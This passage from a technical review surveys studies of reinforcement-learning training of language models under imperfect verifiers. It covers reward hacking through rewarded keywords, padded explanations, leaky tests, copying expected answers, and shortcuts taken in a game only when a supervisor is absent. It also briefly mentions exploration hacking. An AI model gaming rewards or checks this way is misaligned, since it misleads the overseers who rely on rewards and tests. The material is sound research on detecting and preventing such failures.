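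In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random verifier errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on some other property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid the error. Systematic error rates can therefore change as the policy changes during training, while random error rates stay constant.

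### Random errors and Youden's index

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it rewards a correct response, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it rewards a wrong one. If errors are random, the average reward is TPR for a correct response and FPR for a wrong one. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1, a coin flip has J = 0, and a verifier that rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones has a negative J.

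Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how J drives GRPO. Let w be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. The average reward is then

m = TPR − J·w,

and because each reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). A correct response therefore has an average advantage of (TPR − m)/σ, and a wrong one has (FPR − m)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.

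In the simplest version of the model, one adjustable number controls the policy: the log-odds of answering wrongly. A policy-gradient update changes this number by −η·w(1 − w)·J/σ, where η is the learning rate. A small change in the log-odds changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Combining the two steps gives

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]².

Since η, σ and the squared term are all positive, the sign of J alone determines whether the probability of a wrong answer, w, rises or falls. It shrinks towards 0 if J is positive, grows towards 1 if J is negative, and has no systematic drift at J = 0. Rad and colleagues call this change at J = 0 a phase transition. By their approximation, a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one to reach the same w. Training can reduce w only if the policy already answers correctly some of the time, because w doesn't change when it is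 exactly 1.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps while randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
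| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. The runs can't show that noise doesn't affect final accuracy, because they stopped while the noisy ones were still less accurate. Even in the theory, noise can affect final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty, because the policy then settles where the pull towards the reference policy balances the pull of the reward, and that point depends on J.

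Another experiment shows how much random error training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with probability p, inverted all the test results in a group together. Inverting all the rewards reverses the sign of every advantage A, so the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. The false positive and false negative rates both equal p here, so 1 − 2p equals J. With 20% of groups inverted, 60% of the average learning signal remains.

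Late in training, the model's average score on held-out problems was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 with 20% of groups inverted, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference from the noiseless score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Inverting single rollouts seems to do more harm than inverting whole groups, which is plausible because an error in one rollout also changes how the others in its group compare. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 in two runs with inverted rollouts and 0.891 in six runs with inverted groups.

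Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time the model was given a problem, so these runs don't test the effect of a persistent flaw. Two other runs in the study, in which a language model predicted the test results, come closer. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results.

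### An accurate verifier with a blind spot

A verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has a high J of 0.9, but it can still give its highest average reward to one kind of wrong answer. This happens if all of its false positives are of that kind and it always accepts them. Those wrong answers then receive an average reward of 1, while correct answers receive 0.95.

The next table shows how training changes a policy that starts with 40% correct answers, 3% exploits and 57% other wrong answers. Each unit of training multiplies the probability of a behaviour by *e* raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is one of the update rules that Rad and colleagues analyse, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

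| Units of training | Correct | Exploit | Other wrong answers | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 52% | 48% | about 0 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 8% | 92% | about 0 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

Accuracy first climbs to 90% and then collapses, while the reward rises throughout. J changes even though the verifier does not, because the false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently produces. Training removes the wrong answers that the verifier catches, so the exploit makes up a growing share of the rest. J reaches zero when exploits are 95% of all wrong answers, and accuracy peaks then. The equation for w still gives the correct direction of change at each instant, but J measured before training does not determine where training ends.

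Exploration changes this average too. If a higher temperature raised the exploit's share of wrong answers from 5% to 20%, the false positive rate would rise to 20% and J would fall to 0.75, even with the same verifier. Drawing more rollouts from the same policy does not change J.

In the version of the update without a KL penalty, a behaviour's growth also depends on how common it already is, so a rare exploit with a small reward advantage might take far longer to dominate than the table suggests. However, the example understates the exploit's advantage on hard problems. It assumes the policy can simply produce correct answers more often, but on a hard problem the policy can only make honest attempts more often, and some of those fail. If one attempt in five succeeds, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.19 under this verifier, while the exploit still earns 1. That gap is much larger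 than the 0.05 in the example, and it fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits took hold on hard problems and stayed flat on easy ones.

### How accepted errors gain on correct answers

An exploit can become more common during training even when it receives no more reward than a correct answer. To study this case, Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let m again be the average reward, which is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let h be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then m(1 − h).

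Suppose m rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while h rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Reward has gone up by 10 points, but correctness has fallen from 0.45 to 0.42. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

m · (dh/dt) > (1 − h) · (dm/dt).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses overall. Moya and colleagues prove that, under idealised continuous training, a run passes through a pair of policies that meets the definition of reward hacking if and only if this inequality holds at some point.

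What makes h grow depends on how the three groups of responses share the policy's parameters. For hacks (H), correct responses (G) and rejected responses (N), let s be the direction in which a small parameter change raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The log-odds of the hacked share, log(h/(1 − h)), then change at the rate

m(1 − m) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The first term in the brackets is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. In the coding task from the first section, the last-element program is shorter than the program that compares every element, so learning to write complete, runnable functions might help it more. The leakage can also be negative, in which case learning to be correct favours correct responses over hacks.

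The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with h because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. An increase in the hacked share therefore promotes further growth, although negative leakage can still outweigh this effect.

As a baseline, a policy with only three possible responses, one of each type and each with its own adjustable score, has a leakage of −1 and a squared distance of 2. The expression in brackets becomes 2h − 1, so hacks gain on correct answers only if they are already more common. This may not hold for a neural network, because training on one response changes the probability of many others. The terms also can't be calculated from verifier rewards alone, because that requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

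### One task, several kinds of error

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task, adding and subtracting decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a verifier that was always right and introduced one error at a time. Training lasted up to 500 steps, with 256 rollouts per step in groups of four. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in one attempt.

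| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
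| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage here because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Systematic false positives left the models with much lower accuracy. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was rewarding almost every response by about step 50, which left little to learn from. Rewarding the keywords "Certainly!" and "python" had very different effects because each keyword brought a style of answer with it. A model that began with "Certainly!" then solved the problem in the usual way, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

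Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the starting policy's responses that contain the trigger, as scored by a perfect verifier. A negative value means that responses with the trigger tend to be worse than others. They train one model for each of 51 three-word phrases.

Rewarding the phrase "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13, produced a model that repeated the prompt and solved 2% of problems. When the rewarded phrase was "to the result", which was about as common but had a conditional advantage of +0.27, accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage (−0.14), but it appeared in only 5.9% of responses. That phrase gradually disappeared, and the model reached 89% accuracy.

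That last case counts against exposure as a general predictor. A phrase that appears in 5.9% of 256 rollouts and is always rewarded earns reward about 15 times per step. Yet in the mathematics runs of Lyu and colleagues, patterns with far lower exposure took over. One possible reason for the difference is that the arithmetic models improved so quickly that correct answers soon earned nearly as much as the phrase did. Whatever the reason, an exposure threshold from one task shouldn't be applied to another.

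The initial error rate did not predict the damage either. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halves the range of accepted errors, but it led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, probably because one-sided errors push the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

### Hacking by padding

These keywords were artificial. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more natural error in a verifier that checked explanations of access-control decisions. An access-control policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model had to name the features responsible for a decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can work out the true reasons for every decision and score each explanation exactly.

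The exact reward penalised both missing reasons and irrelevant ones. The imperfect verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. This is a common way to judge explanations, but adding irrelevant features can never lower the score, so a model that cites every feature scores very well.

A 4-billion-parameter model started with a true reward of 0.731 on access policies it had not seen. Training on the exact reward for 150 steps raised this to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training on the sufficiency check raised the proxy reward to 0.940, but the true reward fell to 0.667. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. Training on a second verifier, which rewarded finding the real reasons but did not penalize irrelevant ones, ended with a proxy reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

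This is hacking even by the stricter definition from the first section, because the model ended up worse than it started. The fall from 0.731 to 0.667 is modest compared with standard errors of around 0.02. The gap between this model and those trained on the exact reward is larger, at 0.20. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, software and settings. The sufficiency check did harm in all ten replications, and in seven the loss exceeded two standard errors, but its size varied too much to predict.

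Each verifier's selection error, measured before training, is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency check had an error of 20.8%. A verifier that misread each feature at random with probability 0.30 had a higher error, 30.8%, but its random misreading weakened learning without producing padding. A verifier that checked only the final decision ranked explanations no better than chance, with an error of 50.4%. It also caused little hacking, because every rollout soon got the decision right, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no learning signal.

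### A leaky test suite that did little harm

The best evidence for the benign view comes from real test suites. Zhang preregistered the analysis and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 MBPP tasks. Five runs used the original tests and five used the extended tests, each for 400 steps. Zhang then used the extended tests to score all ten runs on 292 held-out tasks.

Training on the extended tests gave a held-out pass rate only 0.20 points higher than training on the original tests. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss. The original tests therefore made the model hardly worse, but they gave 8.37 points more reward during training, so a developer watching the reward would have overestimated the model's ability.

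Accepted errors did not become more common either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Their share was flat in a second model family and fell in a third, and it did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. On tasks that an earlier check had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the others.

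These errors persisted, but training did not amplify them, probably because there was no general habit for the policy to learn. The mistakes had little in common. On the task where wrong programs earned the most reward, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another. Padding an explanation works on every prompt, but a program that happens to pass three weak tests is of no use on the next task. The untrained models also made most of the same mistakes, which suggests that training with these tests left old errors uncorrected and did not introduce new ones.

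The extended tests also reject some correct programs, so the experiment compares two imperfect test suites. It could not reliably detect a true loss much smaller than 1.5 points. On the 47 held-out tasks with leaky tests, the model trained on the original suite did 1.6 points worse. Five tasks accounted for most of that gap, and the other model families did not clearly reproduce it.

### Whether false positives or false negatives hurt more

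For systematic errors, the arithmetic experiments give a fairly clear answer. Models worked around false negatives, while false positives stopped or reversed their progress. (A verifier that rejected every correct answer in some whole subject would leave nothing to work around, as Egashira and colleagues point out.)

The evidence conflicts on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues found that false positives did, with a final accuracy of 14.6% compared with 16.0% for false negatives. In the arithmetic task, a 50% rate of false negatives was worse for OLMo and slightly better for Qwen. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which false negatives did more harm. Plesner and colleagues varied the two rates separately but conclude that their design can't answer the question.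 They used separate random draws to decide whether to reject all the correct results in a group and whether to accept all the wrong ones. When only one of these happens, every rollout gets the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

The policies' accuracy may explain part of the conflict. In the equation for w, learning speed depends on J/σ, and σ differs between the two kinds of error. At the Python experiment's starting accuracy of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 for the verifier that only rejects correct answers and 0.44 for the one that only accepts wrong ones. A policy trained with the first verifier should therefore learn about 2.3 times as fast as one trained with the second. For groups of eight, which the actual runs used, the predicted ratio is about 1.25. Above 50% accuracy, false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

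This fits the Python result and the OLMo result, since OLMo spent much of its training above 50%. It does not fit Qwen, which followed a similar path and showed a small difference the other way. Rad and colleagues explain their finding differently, by how quickly errors vanish late in training. But under their formulas, errors vanish faster when there are no false negatives, which would favour the verifier that did worse.

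### Improvement under random rewards

If rewards are unrelated to correctness, J is zero and a policy should not improve. Rad and colleagues found a gain of only 0.6 points in this case. Gupta and Joshi review an exception. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

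One explanation involves clipping, which the theory of J ignores because it has little effect when steps are small. Plesner and colleagues show that it matters when steps are larger. When every group has a 50% chance of inverted rewards, the effects of positive and negative advantages cancel only while the new probabilities stay within the clipping limits. Beyond those limits, the net effect pulls the probabilities back. This pull does not depend on which answers are correct, but it can still change which habits the model uses most. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code, which happens to work well on these problems.

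A second explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Random rewards might then have helped Qwen recall memorised answers. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, but that lower entropy is not enough to improve accuracy. They argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. In Gupta and Joshi's account of these results, the gains depend on the model's strength and also appear outside the Qwen family. The dispute is unresolved, but it does mean that rising accuracy is weak evidence that a verifier is informative, especially on benchmarks older than the model.

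### What makes an error harmful

Training can amplify a verifier error only if the policy can produce the responses that trigger it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned model that never used the word, the flaw had no effect. They also rewarded wrong answers of a certain length, but this only delayed most runs because the models had trouble producing answers of that length. The exploit worked best for lengths of around 300, which is also where training with a correct verifier had been moving the responses.

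The verifier also has to reward the error consistently. When it accepted "python" answers 80% of the time instead of always, accuracy no longer collapsed. Qwen began to adopt the exploit but started to recover after about 100 steps, presumably once correct answers had become common enough to earn more reward. At 50%, neither model adopted the exploit.

Whether a verifier's errors are consistent across prompts matters more than whether they are consistent on a single prompt. The leaky test suites erred consistently on each prompt but not across prompts. Wrong answer keys are similar, since each one rewards a particular wrong answer to a particular problem. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Zhu and Kang that replaced answers in the key with a model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8, so errors of this kind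 do real damage, but the damage grows gradually with their number.

The effect of model scale is harder to judge. A more capable policy solves more problems legitimately, so exploits compete with more correct solutions, but it can also carry out exploits that a weaker one can't. The arithmetic experiments gave the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the leaky-suite result covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all the evidence comes from small or medium-sized models of one family. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models larger than 32 billion parameters.

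Some exploits emerge late in training, so short trials can miss them. Padding was visible within the first 50 steps. In two other studies in the survey, the proxy reward and the true reward diverged later. This happened at about step 250 with a logic-puzzle checker and at about step 450 with a language-model judge of mathematics, so a 400-step trial with that judge would have missed the problem.

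## When wider exploration prevents hacking

If a policy has never sampled a correct solution to a problem, a shortcut that earns partial credit may be the highest-scoring behaviour in every group, and training will reinforce it. Wider sampling can prevent this if the policy can reach a correct solution and the verifier rewards that solution more than the shortcut. If the rewards are equal, the correct solution can persist alongside the shortcut, but the reward does not favour it.

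### When breadth helps and when it hurts

Suppose a verifier runs ten tests on each program and gives a reward equal to the fraction passed. In 20% of rollouts, the policy writes a shortcut that handles only the most common inputs and passes six tests. In 1%, it writes a correct program, which passes all ten. In the other 79%, the program passes none.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability that a group produces an update but contains no example of some rare rewarded behaviour. If the rare behaviour has probability τ and all rewarded behaviour together has probability μ, a group of N rollouts does this with probability

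(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term counts every group without the rare behaviour. The other two remove groups in which all rollouts earn the same reward, since those produce no update. Here τ is 0.01 and μ is 0.21.

| Rollouts in the group | Group contains a correct program | Group reinforces only the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 32% |
| 8 | 8% | 77% |
| 16 | 15% | 83% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
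| 512 | 99% | 0.6% |

Very small groups often contain only failures, so the policy learns little about either the shortcut or the correct program. Groups of 8 or 16 nearly always produce an update, but it usually reinforces only the shortcut. Only much larger groups regularly include the correct program.

The correct program also becomes harder to sample as the shortcut spreads. If the shortcut grows to 99% by taking probability from everything else in proportion, the correct program falls from 1% to about 0.01%. A group of 8 then contains it about once in a thousand groups, and a group of 512 about once in sixteen. When a group does contain the correct program, that program gets a large advantage because it outscores every shortcut in the group. Wide sampling can therefore find the correct program before the shortcut takes over, and it leaves some chance of recovering afterwards.

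Now suppose the common program is correct but passes only six of the ten tests because the other four contain mistakes. The rare program passes all ten by copying the expected answers out of the test file. The propensities and rewards are unchanged, so the table still applies with the labels swapped. Wide sampling now finds the exploit, and training replaces the correct program with it. Narrow sampling would probably have kept the policy on the correct program for longer.

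If the correct program and the exploit both pass all ten tests, they earn the same reward, so neither can displace the other through reward. Once the policy stops producing failing programs, every advantage is zero, however many rollouts the group contains. Before that point, training tends to favour whichever of the two is already more common, as in the three-response policy that Moya and colleagues analysed. Wide sampling can keep a rare correct program from disappearing, but it can't remove an exploit that passes every test.

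This matters most on hard prompts, where, as Lyu and colleagues point out, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group. Extra correct samples would help most on these prompts, but are also hardest to get there.

### Hundreds of rollouts per prompt

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, make the most direct case for very wide sampling. Their theory treats the policy as choosing one token from a large vocabulary in which some tokens are correct. Let Q⁺ be the total probability of the correct tokens and Q⁻ that of the incorrect ones. After one update, Q⁺ changes in proportion to

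(R⁺ − S)·Q⁻·A + (S − R⁻)·Q⁺·B + S·(Q⁺·U⁻ − Q⁻·U⁺).

R⁺ and R⁻ are the rewards for correct and incorrect tokens, and S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability. A and B are the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled correct and incorrect tokens. U⁺ and U⁻ are the same sums over the unsampled correct and incorrect tokens.

The first term is the gain from raising the sampled correct tokens, and the second is the gain from lowering the sampled incorrect ones. Neither can be negative, but the third term can, because when S is positive the update pushes down every token that the group missed, including correct ones. More rollouts shrink this term. On average, a token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to the sums for missed tokens. When p is 1%, this contribution is 85% of p² with 16 rollouts and 0.6% with 512.

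The proof assumes that the reward identifies correct tokens perfectly. But the algebra uses only the rewards, so with an imperfect verifier the result applies to all the tokens the verifier accepts, correct or not. Wide sampling then makes each update more likely to raise the proxy reward, whether through correct answers or exploits.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per prompt. They continued training it in two ways, one with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and the other with 128 prompts per step and 512 rollouts per prompt.

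| Continued training | Rollouts drawn | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 per prompt | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 per prompt | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 per prompt | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The second and third runs in the table drew similar numbers of rollouts, so the wider run didn't do better merely by sampling more. It also finished sooner because the hardware generated large batches about twice as fast. Of its rollouts, 62% came from groups with mixed results, compared with 41% for the narrow run, so less of its sampling was wasted.

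The wider method had a real but small lead of 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 problem instances, with about 140 hours of training for each method. On some hard benchmarks, neither method improved consistently. The wide run also used eight times as many rollouts per step and a correspondingly higher learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more rollouts per prompt. The experiment shows that breadth can restart stalled learning, but it does not show that breadth displaced any exploit, because the rewarded responses were not audited.

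Plyusov and colleagues found, however, that the total probability of correct responses can rise while correct responses that a group of rollouts missed lose probability to the ones it sampled. They simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. Small and very large groups preserved most of the correct actions' initial probability, and groups of intermediate size preserved the least. They saw a similar pattern in a language model on competition mathematics and instruction following. Training with groups of 8 rather than 2 made the model more accurate on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems when it had 256 attempts. If the common rewarded behaviour is an exploit, a modest increase in breadth could therefore put the correct solution at a greater disadvantage, as it does between 2 and 16 rollouts in the first table.

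Other experiments disagree about how far breadth should go:

- Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on how best to divide a fixed sampling budget. The best number of rollouts per prompt rose with the budget and then levelled off, with no further gain from going beyond 512 to as many as 2,048. On hard problems, the extra rollouts helped by finding rare successes. On easy ones, they made the policy more reliable at problems it could already solve.
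- *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that programming runs with 128, 256 and 512 rollouts per prompt all collapsed during training, although the run with 512 had first reached the best score of any setting when allowed five attempts per problem.
- In *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of text-based games, groups of 32 beat groups of 512 at the game Snake when each run had 25,600 rollouts in total. On the easiest version, the final scores were 0.824 and 0.585.

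The Snake result is probably due to the number of updates, because 25,600 rollouts make 800 groups of 32 but only 50 groups of 512. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that small groups improve faster at first but level off at lower performance. The case for using hundreds of rollouts is therefore strongest for long runs and for policies that have already stalled.

### Pushing a policy off a shortcut

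Developers can also widen exploration by changing what the policy tends to try. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for query rewriting, in which a model rephrases a search query to help a search system find better documents. The reward was NDCG@10, a standard score for how highly relevant documents rank among the first ten results.

When Wang and colleagues reproduced earlier methods, the models learned to copy the original query. Copying was safe because the search system already did well on the original wording, and even sensible rewrites often lowered the score. One earlier method had also told the model to leave a query unchanged if it could not find a better one. The researchers replaced that instruction with one that encouraged alternatives, then tried penalizing exact copies slightly in the reward.

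| Training condition | Search score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows the original query | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages alternatives | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Prompt encourages alternatives, and copies incur a penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

All of the improvement came from the new prompt. The penalty nearly eliminated copying but lowered the score slightly, probably because some queries were already as good as the model could make them.

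Wang and colleagues describe the copying as reward hacking, but it differs from the exploits in earlier sections. The reward was the search score itself, so the verifier wasn't scoring copies too highly. The policy had settled on a mediocre behaviour while better ones, with higher rewards, were within reach, so both conditions for breadth to help held. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can get stuck for lack of exploration, but it doesn't show that exploration can overcome a verifier that over-rewards an exploit.

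Çağatan and Zhao (2026) report less encouraging results in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid games. In some of these games, the proxy reward differs from the true reward.

In one of them, Boat Race, the policy earns a reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction around a track. The models learned to step on and off a single tile. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, this loop earned a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models found the loop immediately and never sampled a full lap.

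However, finding a full lap might not have helped much. A far larger model that completed laps without this training had a true reward of 48 but a proxy reward of only 24. Laps therefore earned about two points more proxy reward than the loop, a difference that variation between rollouts could easily hide.

The reward is even less helpful in a second game, Absent Supervisor. Taking a shortcut through a forbidden area always lowers the true reward, but it is punished only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more proxy reward than the safe route, so training would still favor the shortcut even if the model discovered the safe route. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a proxy reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, so further exploration could hardly have raised it. Its true reward was about 25.

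Çağatan and Zhao used this game to test prompts that encouraged the model to explore by considering unvisited areas and questioning whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, but settled on the shortcut once it found it. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of its last two didn't help either. These results fit the second condition, since more exploration doesn't make a policy prefer a behaviour that the verifier rewards less.

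Wider exploration is more likely to help in a third game, Island Navigation, because its proxy and true rewards are the same. Reaching the goal is worth about 45 points, but the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the game quickly and avoided the penalty for each extra step. One of three runs with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, so the reward could reinforce the better behaviour once a policy had found it. More rollouts might have helped the other runs, but every run used groups of four, and nobody has tested larger groups.

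Çağatan and Zhao also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens. With a weight of 0.01, the models still converged on the same shortcuts, and with 0.1, they produced incoherent text and training broke down. Cheng and colleagues found that an entropy bonus could make both randomness and response length grow out of control on hard mathematics problems, although it helped on easy ones when combined with a KL penalty. One likely reason for these failures is that an entropy bonus mainly encourages variation in each token separately, while completing a lap requires a consistent series of unusual moves.

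Missing a solution in this way is not exploration hacking, which Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define in *Exploration Hacking* as a model strategically altering its exploration to influence the outcome of training.

### When the policy exploits the exploration bonus

A more direct way to encourage variety is to add a diversity bonus to the reward. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, give the usual form as

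total reward = r + λd,

where r is the verifier's reward, d measures diversity or novelty, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is a second proxy reward. The designer wants different ways of solving the problem, but d measures something easier to compute, such as how few phrases two responses share. A policy can raise d without finding any new solutions.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested who should receive the bonus. Training on mathematics, they compared four versions:

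| Responses that receive the diversity bonus | Response length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | stable | good |
| All | grew sharply | fell severely |
| Wrong ones only | grew sharply | fell severely |
| All, with a penalty for length | contained | still poor |

The policy had learned to write long, rambling responses because they differ more from one another. Penalising length stopped this, but the policy could still earn the bonus without solving the problem. When only correct responses could earn the bonus, the model averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO that encourages exploration by raising the upper clipping limit.

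GRPO makes an unrestricted bonus especially risky on hard problems. A group of eight wrong responses normally produces no update. But if seven of them receive a diversity bonus of 0.01 and one receives 0.02, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the most unusual wrong answer an advantage of +2.47. Making λ small does not prevent this in such a group, because the division cancels λ.

Hu and colleagues also claim to prove that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. They write it as a sum of changes in diversity from one token to the next, which is known as potential-based shaping. But that guarantee requires the sum to be the same for every complete response to a prompt. Here the sum equals the diversity of the finished response (apart from a discount factor), so it can change which response scores highest. In practice, the protection came from restricting the bonus to correct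 responses, and possibly from capping it and reducing its weight over time.

The restriction works only as well as the verifier. Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to responses whose final answer matched the answer key, which is a fairly reliable check on mathematics problems. With a less reliable verifier, accepted errors would also receive the bonus, and theirs could be larger than the bonus for correct answers. If a group contains seven similar correct programs and one exploit, and all eight pass every test, the group has no effect on the policy without a bonus. With a bonus, the exploit gets a higher reward because it differs from the others. If the seven correct programs have equal diversity scores, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.47 and each correct program gets −0.35. The exploit's bonus would shrink as the exploit became more common, so the bonus alone might not make it dominate.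 But the bonus would help a rare exploit become established, which is often the slowest stage.

A policy can exploit whatever the verifier doesn't check, even when its final answer is correct. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combined a diversity bonus with a reward that checked only the final answer to school mathematics problems. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text to look more diverse. Giving the bonus only to correct responses would not have prevented this, since the answers were correct. The researchers switched to a learned reward model that scored the response's quality, but such a model makes errors of its own. It isn't clear why Hu and colleagues' model didn't pad its correct answers too. Their cap on the bonus may have helped, and the two studies measured diversity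 differently.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a similar restriction for tasks without a single right answer. A response earns the diversity bonus only if its quality score passes a threshold based on five responses from the starting model. This excludes off-topic or malformed responses, provided the quality scorer detects them.

Restricting the bonus also has a drawback, which is that a group with no accepted response receives no bonus, so the bonus can't directly help the policy find its first correct solution to that problem. It can still help indirectly, since behavior learned on other problems may carry over. Hu and colleagues found that their method left fewer training problems without any correct response than the exploration methods they compared it with.

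Orney and colleagues accept more risk in return for more exploration. They score a set of responses by multiplying its average reward by the diversity of its strategies, so a set in which every response fails scores zero. Every response in the set shares the credit, so an unsuccessful response can gain probability if it makes a partly successful set more varied. They intend this because a promising strategy may fail several times before it works. The same rule would also reinforce a failed attempt at an exploit.

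## Picking the best of many samples with a faulty score

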